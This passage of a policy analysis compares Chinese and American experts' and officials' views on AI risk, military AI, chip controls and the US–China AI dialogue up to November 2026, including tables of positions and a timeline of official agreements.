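| What is the main danger? | Fu: countries turn AI on each other and the machines win. Zhou: accidents between rival forces. Miao: failures and misuse in the economy and society. | Allen: unexpected failures and rapid escalation. Amodei and Pottinger: China overtakes the United States. Buchanan: China gains abilities that the United States lacks. Shanahan: AI misleads leaders about nuclear threats. |
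| What does a lead bring? | Fu: neither country can monopolise progress. Zhou: the two leaders will dominate arms sales. Miao: silent on any lasting advantage. | Amodei and Pottinger: far greater strength for decades. Buchanan: better intelligence and cyber operations. Kahl: relative gains, but no true dominance. |
| What should governments restrain? | Fu: AI weapons and hostile uses of AI. Zhou: AI in nuclear command. Miao: companies. | Allen: AI-enabled weapons. Amodei and Pottinger, Buchanan: China's access to chips. Kahl: interference with nuclear command. |
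| How do they describe the rival? | Fu: a country that blocks China's progress. Zhou: a rival China can deal with before trusting it. Miao: a fellow leader that controls the best chips. | Amodei and Pottinger: the country most likely to overtake the United States. Buchanan: an autocracy that AI could strengthen. Kahl: a power that wants to dominate key technologies. |
| Who should move first? | Fu: both, with an end to American efforts to block China. Zhou: both, with three extra steps for Washington. Miao: silent. | Allen and Kahl: both. Amodei and Pottinger: Washington, by tightening controls. Shanahan: Washington, by disclosing its use of AI. |

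On timing, the main contrast is between the Americans who describe superintelligence as imminent and everyone else. Two of the Americans, Allen and Kahl, give no dates. Fu called superintelligence distant in 2019 and did not say in 2025 whether she still thought so, but her argument for cooperation doesn't depend on when it arrives. Among the Chinese authors in the table, only Lu disputes the early dates.

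The Chinese authors disagree about how much a lead in AI matters. Fu has said since 2019 that neither country can monopolise technological progress. But Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Lu, says both countries see AI as a "key commanding height" in the struggle for strategic advantage, and Lu expects AGI to change the distribution of power between countries. On this point Qi and Lu are closer to Amodei and Pottinger than to Fu. The CSIS podcast *AI Diffusion Framework* quotes Amodei and Pottinger's article as saying that the first nations to build powerful AI will gain a strategic advantage over how it develops.

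Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, thinks Washington picked up this idea from Silicon Valley. According to Chen and Chen's *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector must*, he told a Hong Kong forum that the US government expects one country to "squash" others as companies do, and that this expectation may be wrong. He has a point, because China can't go bankrupt or be bought like a company. But a country can gain a great deal from a military lead even if its rival survives.

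Many of the writers are most specific about the restraint they want from the other country. Buchanan and Pottinger want to limit China's access to chips, and Fu wants the United States to stop limiting it. The two sides can disagree even about how to handle a danger that both governments recognise. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. But Fu and Miao both praise open models, which anyone can download.

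Fu's description of the United States varies between versions of her remarks. In the remarks from Paris that the South China Morning Post quotes, she complained of "geopolitical distractions" and blamed no one in particular. The English account by CISS refers to American efforts to block China's progress, while the Chinese version says that American "blockade and suppression" (*fengsuo he daya*) poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. Miao is milder than Fu is in any version that names the United States. He treats American control of chips as a problem for Chinese engineers to solve and says almost nothing about American policy. He isn't asking Washington for anything, so he doesn't need to explain, as Fu does, why cooperation has failed.

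The Americans are often harsher than the Chinese. Chhabra told the Senate that decisions made now would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states built the most advanced systems. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, wrote of "Communist China" in American Global Strategies' *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (2025). His version of the dominance narrative, which doesn't depend on AGI, is that the country that dominates the technology sector will probably win the contest of the century. He also accused China of trying to make the world dependent on Huawei's AI.

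The two sides differ most clearly on who should move first. Shanahan asks his own government to act without waiting for China, and none of the Chinese authors in the table asks anything comparable of Beijing. Qi writes that both countries have tried to discipline the riskiest military uses of AI and that China's attempts are "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but his examples suggest the reverse. For the United States, he cites a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI and Directive 3000.09, which binds the Pentagon and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. For China, he cites an initiative and a position paper that urge all countries to be prudent.

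However, the disagreement about trust has narrowed. In 2025, Xiao Qian called rebuilding trust the only viable path, while Kahl said rivals could reach agreements without it. By September 2026, Xiao was arguing for practical cooperation alongside competition (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). She found it remarkable that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

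### Matching authors by date and profession

In December 2020 Fu and Allen largely agreed. Both feared unreliable weapons and escalation, and neither mentioned AGI or called for their own country to lead. Allen warned that talk of "a new technological arms race" would add strain to US–China relations. The two had just spent a year in the same dialogue, so they were unlikely to represent the range of opinion in either country. Three months later Schmidt's commission told Congress that the United States had to stay ahead.

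The retired Chinese and American officers also had similar concerns. In 2019 Yao Yunzhu worried that machines would make war easier to start, and a year later Allen worried that they would make it escalate faster. In 2025 Zhou and Shanahan both wanted people to stay in charge of nuclear decisions, and neither expected a detailed agreement soon. But Shanahan openly discussed weaknesses in American systems and policy, while Zhou didn't do so for any Chinese system.

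By 2025 the civilians were further apart, but how far depends on which two are compared. Kahl is a better match for Fu than Pottinger is, because Kahl now leads the American side of the dialogue she founded, while Pottinger has argued for containing China. Like Fu, Kahl wants the two governments to discuss catastrophes that neither wants, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead. Jake Sullivan has likewise written about winning the competition, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* he discussed what a stable balance with China might look like.

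Fu never says that China should stay or get ahead, but Miao does. The Americans often make the case for competition and the case for restraint in the same article, while in China different people tend to make them to different readers. A comparison of Fu with Kahl therefore includes the American case for competition but leaves out the Chinese one.

### What each account leaves out

Fu's texts omit China's military programmes. In Horizons, Fu writes about the danger of AI weapons and criticises "certain current U.S. policies", but mentions the Chinese military only through position papers on how countries should regulate such weapons. Miao's article leaves the military out too. On another page of the same issue of People's Daily, a military spokesman explained the defence budget for 2026. According to Tracking People's Daily, the budget was 1.94 trillion yuan, up 6.9 percent, and the first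 use he listed was combining mechanization and informatization with intelligentization, the military's shift to AI.

The omission weakens Fu's argument, because she presents the United States as creating rivalry and China as responding. Qi is more balanced and writes that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI.

Some of the American texts don't discuss how China would view an American lead. Amodei and Pottinger want to give the United States a "historic advantage" but don't consider what China might do to prevent it. They overlook the fear Qi describes, that AI could expose the weaker country's nuclear forces to a first strike.

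Zhou gives China's arsenal as 600 warheads. If an American first strike could destroy 95 percent of them, China would have 30 left to retaliate with. If better AI raised that share to 99 percent, China would have six, and missile defences might stop those. Chinese leaders would have to plan for this even if no American president intended to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are the main exception among the Americans, since their whole strategy depends on what a frightened rival would do.

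According to an article in The Wire China, American policymakers also hear that China has little intention of regulating AI and barely discusses its risks. Miao's article is evidence against this view. He lists Chinese rules on generative AI, facial recognition and the labelling of synthetic content, and asks for more rules.

### Why the accounts differ

Different readers and different careers probably explain much of the contrast in tone, and limits on public speech explain most of the Chinese silence about the PLA. The two sides may also genuinely disagree about how close AGI is, but the best Chinese evidence for this comes from Lu, who isn't a former official. These explanations could all be true, and most of the evidence needed to distinguish between them is missing.

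The argument that the intended reader explains the differences rests on the contrast between Fu's English texts and Miao's article. People's Daily seems to fit the same pattern. A few weeks after the May 2026 summit, its English site published the commentary *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, which urged both countries to move past zero-sum thinking and promised opportunities for American businesses. But that commentary had a different author and subject from Miao's article, and the summit took place between the two, any of which could also explain the contrast.

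There is also evidence against this explanation. Fu ends the review of *The Age of AI* in her Horizons essay by writing that "we" must articulate China's own ideas, so she probably wrote at least part of the essay for a Chinese audience. She makes the same appeal for cooperation there as in her other texts. CISS also published the collection with Lu's and Qi's papers in a Chinese edition. The best test would be to compare what one author tells Chinese and foreign readers about the same subject in the same month. Fu's remarks in Paris come close to allowing that comparison. The Chinese version is harsher about Washington but makes the same argument.

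An author's former post may shape their views more than nationality does. Fu and Kissinger both conducted foreign policy and both recommend dialogue. Zhou and Shanahan are retired officers who worry about mistakes in a crisis. Miao ran an industry ministry, and his writing most resembles Buchanan and Collins's on power stations and talent. But Pottinger and Sullivan, who both worked on national security in the White House, have drawn different conclusions about dealing with China.

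These pairs are also easy to choose after the fact. A fair test would be to collect everything that former diplomats, officers and economic officials in both countries have written about AI, and check whether profession or nationality better predicts who asks for restraint. If profession were the better predictor, Chinese and American diplomats would agree with each other more than with the industrial planners in their own countries.

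Another possibility is that China asks for restraint because it is behind. In May 2026 the Fudan scholar Cai (2026) wrote in *Shared safety responsibility* that the United States still had an advantage in several fields of AI. Any limit on both countries would help the one trying to catch up, and an end to export controls would help it more. If this is the main reason, Chinese writers are likely to resist limits in areas where China is strong. Fu's defence of open models fits that prediction.

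They should also lose interest in restraint as China catches up, but Fu's advice hardly changed while Kahl's estimate of the American lead in models shrank from a year or two to about six months. The chip controls tightened over the same period, so her consistency is hard to interpret. But the controls can't have caused her appeal, because she was already arguing against a technological split in 2019, three years before the controls of October 2022.

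People can also say that the PLA refused to discuss AI because it was behind and had weaknesses to hide. If being behind can explain both a call for talks and a refusal to talk, it doesn't explain either very well. The clearest evidence would come if a Chinese company took a lasting lead in the most advanced models, because Fu and her colleagues would then have to decide whether to ask China to slow down.

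Party discipline gives Chinese former officials a strong reason to leave out the PLA's programmes and stay close to official policy. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that AI development should remain under human control, Xinhua reported, and no Chinese author discussed here disagrees with that principle. Americans can also agree with their government without being subject to such discipline. The pursuit of "global AI dominance" became official American policy in January 2025, according to GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, and O'Brien used the word "dominance" that same month. But Americans also attack their governments in public, as Chhabra did the Biden administration, in which he had served.

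Discipline explains less where Beijing has no settled position. Zhou and Sun Chenghao have disagreed about AI in nuclear command, for example, and nothing obliges Lu to doubt the forecasts for AGI. Closed meetings are one way to test how much discipline matters. If Chinese former officials criticise their own military's plans in private, fear of breaking the rules explains their public silence. If they defend the plans in private too, they may believe that China is responding to American pressure.

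Buchanan and Lu may also sincerely disagree about AGI. In his interview with ChinaTalk in late 2025, Buchanan said that ideas he couldn't prove in 2021, including the central importance of computing power, had since come true. Lu worries about what happens if the investment in chips doesn't lead to a breakthrough. The article in The Wire China offers a less flattering explanation of the American view, arguing that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. That may explain why the companies repeat the claim, but it doesn't show that Buchanan disbelieves it.

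China's emphasis on factories in its AI spending is consistent with a government that thinks AGI is far off, but also with one that can't buy enough chips to train the largest models. If Washington lifted its chip export controls and Chinese companies still put most of their money into applications, that would suggest that the two countries have different beliefs about AGI. If the companies instead rushed to build enormous training centres, the chip shortage was probably the reason for the earlier emphasis on factories.

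The Brookings and Tsinghua teams could learn something much sooner if each participant anonymously wrote down the probability that by 2030 an AI system will be able to do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. If the typical Chinese answer were 10 percent and the typical American answer 50 percent, the two sides would have a disagreement to discuss. If both were around 30 percent, the difference in their published work would have to come from something other than their forecasts.

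## Whose views these are and whether they shaped policy

One has to compare Fu's texts with the Chinese government's own, and then look at what both governments have done since 2023, to judge whether anyone in power in Beijing agrees with the two teams or whether either government acts on their advice. A poll of the teams would show only what the participants believe.

### Fu Ying and the official documents

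Most of Fu's main points have counterparts in official Chinese statements. China's foreign ministry published a position paper on military AI in December 2021 and the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, collects statements by serving officials from the same years.

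| Subject | Fu Ying | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI weapons should comply with existing international law (December 2020) | The same (December 2021) |
| Military restraint | Both countries need it (December 2020) | Major countries should not seek absolute military advantage (December 2021) |
| Grading | Five levels of autonomy, an idea from the Chinese team (December 2020) | Tiers and categories for military AI, without named levels (December 2021) |
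| An international body | An inclusive governance committee (December 2020) | Discussions at the UN about an international institution (October 2023) |
| Loss of control | Machines may win if countries turn AI on each other (February 2025) | AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" (July 2023) |
| American restrictions | Geopolitical interference makes AI less safe (February 2025) | No technological monopolies or coercive measures to hold other countries back (October 2023) |

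Fu wrote about weapons before the position paper appeared, so she can't have copied its views on them. The ministry may have borrowed from her, but more probably both drew on what Chinese diplomats had been saying at the UN since at least 2018. The tiers look most like a borrowed idea. However, Chinese regulators sort many things into tiers, including data under the Data Security Law of June 2021.

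Serving officials warned about loss of control before Fu did in Paris. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments." In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against "reckless competition among countries." Fu combined the two warnings in Paris three weeks later. She recalls giving her warning in 2019, which would be earlier than either man. By July 2026 Xi was also calling for measures "to forestall loss of control," according to MIRI.

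Fu's own contribution is mostly in the reasoning. In the Initiative, the ministry objected that coercive measures hold other countries back, and Fu turned this objection into an argument about safety. State media still use the simpler version. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a China Daily editorial from November, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China.

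Fu also gives the United States and China a larger role than the ministry does. In September 2026 its spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wanted the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is a difference of emphasis, since Fu doesn't oppose a UN role.

The most revealing omission from her case against a total ban is China's 2018 call for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. She may have left it out to avoid openly contradicting Beijing.

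### Messenger, adviser or advocate

Fu, Zhou and their colleagues may be messengers who say in public what Beijing would like foreigners to hear without committing the government to it. The overlap in the table supports this, as do CISS's stated aim of serving Chinese foreign policy and the defence ministry's probable approval of Zhou's article in 2020. But Zhou and Sun Chenghao disagree about AI in nuclear command, and messengers should deliver the same message. If Beijing was using Fu to test reactions to the five levels, it had dropped them by 2022, when its paper for the UN included only two classes of weapon.

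Another reading is that they are independent advisers who say what they think. The best recent evidence comes from Xiao Qian, an academic, not a former official. She wrote in the American magazine Foreign Policy on 31 August 2026 that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the new government dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it. CISS's Chinese translation of the article keeps the criticism. But she was criticising how Beijing pursues its policy, much as Fu did in 2019 when she complained about slow translations. None of the texts discussed here opposes a Chinese policy outright.

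The remaining possibility is that they promote their own ideas as long as these don't contradict policy. This explanation fits the evidence best, though it would also fit almost any evidence short of open dissent.

A better test is whether the former officials keep supporting something after Beijing turns against it. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. A year later Zhou was still recommending regular nuclear talks. This is only slight evidence against the view that they are Beijing's messengers, because Beijing had suspended the talks without rejecting them in principle.

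American negotiators should treat these proposals as ideas Beijing tolerates, not as offers. The Noema article about the five levels shows that a Chinese team was free to suggest them, but it doesn't show whether the PLA would accept them.

### What the two governments did

The table lists the main official steps and, where there is one, an earlier proposal that resembles the result.

| Date | Occasion | Result | Earlier proposal |
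|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Fu, 2020 |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | One meeting | Fu, 2020 |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Schmidt's commission, 2021 |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi in Busan | Trade truce, but no AI dialogue | None |
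| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI | Several, including Kissinger and Allison, 2023 |
| September 2026 | Trade talks, then Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Hass and Chan, and Qi, both 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to Washington, agreement to keep people involved in major military decisions | Allen, 2020 |

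MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the Geneva meeting went badly. The US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes it as an exchange on technological risks, global governance and each side's other concerns.

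A second round was never on the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025, and Fudan University describes the dialogue as stalled. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, Xi named AI as one area where the two countries could cooperate, according to the Chinese account. They didn't agree to restart the talks until May 2026.

In September the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue." The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't show that either government expects machines far more capable than people.

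The two governments also count the meetings differently, because China includes one held before the leaders announced the dialogue. The Chinese commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had already held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) accordingly refers to a "next round" in November. The Trump administration described the November talks as the first, Yeni Şafak reported.

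Whether it has met since is unclear. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, gave the agreed date as the 27th, evidently of November. Three days before that, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the meeting as due that month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that "no major military operation" should start without a person, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

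Those promises differ because a general could approve an operation in which his drones then choose 200 targets by themselves. A person would have been involved in launching the operation but not in deciding whom to strike. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the same problem of whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every attack.

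The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz reported that the foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. Beijing may have agreed to what Bessent described, but so far the evidence for the military part comes from the American side. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

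### Did the unofficial talks have any influence?

The CISS–Brookings talks may have influenced policy. They began in 2019, four years before the two governments agreed to talk, and the teams sent reports to government departments. Several official steps also resemble what team members had recommended, but none of this proves that the governments acted because of the talks.

Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 percent chance that the talks influenced the governments. She puts the chance of an official agreement to talk by the end of 2023 at 90 percent if the talks had influence and 80 percent if they had none, because the two leading AI powers had many other reasons to meet. The agreement then raises her estimate of the chance that the talks had influence only from 50 to 53 percent.

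A distinctive detail would give her much stronger evidence. If the official text used a definition found only in the CISS–Brookings glossaries, she might put the chance of that at 30 percent if there had been influence and 1 percent if there had not. Her confidence that there was influence would then rise from 50 to 97 percent.

The public record contains no policy distinctive enough to trace to these views. The Lima statement looks like the best candidate, but American officials already had the idea without a Track II dialogue. Schmidt's commission had told Congress in 2021 to seek that commitment from Beijing, and Washington had adopted a similar rule for its own forces in 2022. A channel for incidents is an even more familiar idea, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963.

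The best sign of a connection to policy is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. Its writer had spoken to core participants in Track II talks and to someone involved in China's official negotiations. The article suggests that the November meeting might define which risks count as major and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also suggests rules on which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

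The two teams had worked on those definitions and differed on some, including "loss of control". But any negotiator setting up an incident channel would have to ask what an incident is. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, raised the question in comments to AFP that The Straits Times published. The article also doesn't make clear whether the suggestions came from the negotiator, the Track II participants or the writer.

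There is also evidence that the unofficial talks did not greatly influence policy. If they had prepared the Chinese government for a technical discussion, that should have been visible in Geneva, but the two delegations there were badly matched. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the 2026 restart of government talks to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses. Trump and Xi agreed to talk five weeks later.

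Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and preparations for it run through the two countries' trade talks, according to United Daily News. They are not the obvious contacts for retired diplomats and officers either. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) reported that on 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place, and its spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department. Fu's old ministry evidently doesn't run the dialogue, or at least didn't want to speak for it.

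Xiao doesn't claim much influence for the unofficial (Track II) talks. She writes that experts already discuss many of the technical questions there and that the main obstacles are political. On this evidence, the talks probably helped some people on both sides understand each other. There is no good public evidence that any official agreement depended on them.

Better evidence may exist in government files. CISS and Brookings sent summary reports, which would be more useful with a list of recipients and any notes the recipients made. Drafts of the Lima statement might show who proposed the sentence on nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan and Chhabra could say whether they had read the reports before they dealt with Chinese officials. Researchers can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, although many will remain classified. Comparable Chinese files may never become public.

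Participants' testimony would need to be read with some care, because the institutes and their donors have an interest in claiming success, while officials may prefer to deny that outsiders gave them an idea. Edelman, one of the American participants, values the deniability of such talks, but that deniability also makes their influence hard to trace.

### What the government dialogue could achieve

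MIRI takes the most hopeful view of Beijing's intentions. It argues that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to work with other countries on AI governance, and it quotes Xi, Premier Li Qiang and several scientists. The statements come from the top of the Chinese system and have become more specific about loss of control. But MIRI set out to collect promising statements, so its memo can't show how they compare with what Chinese leaders say about winning. Apart from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, none of the official statements it quotes limits a particular Chinese weapon or model.

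MacCarthy and Schonander expect much less. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and faults that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. They also think the analyst Paul Triolo is too ambitious in suggesting that the two sides agree on red lines for a crisis mechanism.

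They use the Lima statement as their model. They argue that each country already had its own reasons for wanting people to control nuclear weapons, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. If that is right, the statement didn't restrain either country, though it may still have reassured them.

The leaders agreed on a channel for incidents two months after MacCarthy and Schonander's article, going a little further than the two had expected. The channel is part of what Triolo wanted, but its details are still missing, and an exchange of technical experts may be the best way to work them out.

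Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls his approach "AI safety in parallel." In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), he argues that each country should make its own AI safer whatever the other does, and that the two should share some of what they learn. Knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it, so he suggests sharing a technique if it makes a model, say, 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He also thinks Americans could learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its censorship.

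Sheehan doesn't expect the two sides to believe each other's promises. But he thinks an American who questions Chinese officials about a particular danger will soon find out whether they have thought about it seriously, which is some evidence of what they might do. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win.

In the hypothetical game where each country chooses to hold back or race, better information of this kind helps only if racing while the other holds back brings only a modest reward. If the leading country expects a lasting advantage, the two countries would need an enforceable agreement, which Sheehan treats as a bonus rather than an immediate goal.

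According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued in July that talks could give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses in AI. This less cooperative reason for talking may help persuade Americans who distrust Beijing, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

Xiao thinks the most promising place to start is misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. She suggests the governments identify infrastructure that needs special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. Bessent had described the purpose of the talks in similar terms in May, so the two sides could probably begin there quickly.

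But this starting point leaves out the dangers that Fu, Zhou and Yao wrote about, which come from what governments do to each other. Fudan University notes that Bessent's focus on non-state actors moves the discussion away from military competition. The Chinese translation of Xiao's article is slightly broader. Its first category is simply misuse of AI, which could include misuse by a state, although the examples that follow are mostly about criminals and terrorists.

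Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The leaders still met and discussed AI, so that discussion didn't depend on her condition. The condition may matter more for a technical exchange, which requires participants to reveal information.

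MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan all want to keep chips out of the safety talks, and Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. Keeping chips out will be hard. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and his department helped write the new chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Fudan University also calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the talks.

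### Is China trying to slow the United States?

Some Americans suspect that China calls for restraint to slow the United States down. Bessent came close to this view in May when he said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, though he favours the dialogue. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

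If China is using the talks to hold American companies back, it has had little success so far. Nothing the two governments have announced would slow an American laboratory. Reporting an incident doesn't delay the next model, and neither does keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons. Washington has also tightened its chip controls while the talks continued. Anthropic did withdraw a new model in June 2026, but in response to an American government order restricting foreign access, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe.

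China's motive also matters less than the terms, because a rule that binds both countries equally can be worth having even if one proposed it for selfish reasons. Sheehan's approach is even safer for the United States, because it would adopt only measures it wanted anyway.

The suspicion is more reasonable when applied to the military understanding from Shenzhen. If American commanders always waited for a person to approve a strike and Chinese commanders secretly didn't, American forces would react more slowly in a war. A Chinese general could fear the reverse. Neither army can inspect the other's software, so the side that kept to the understanding could end up at a disadvantage.

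Talks between officers wouldn't remove that problem, but they could establish what each side thinks it has promised. The two militaries now have forums for such talks. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and a working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shanghai group discussed unsafe encounters, and progress on a separate memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow. The article doesn't mention AI as a subject of either meeting.
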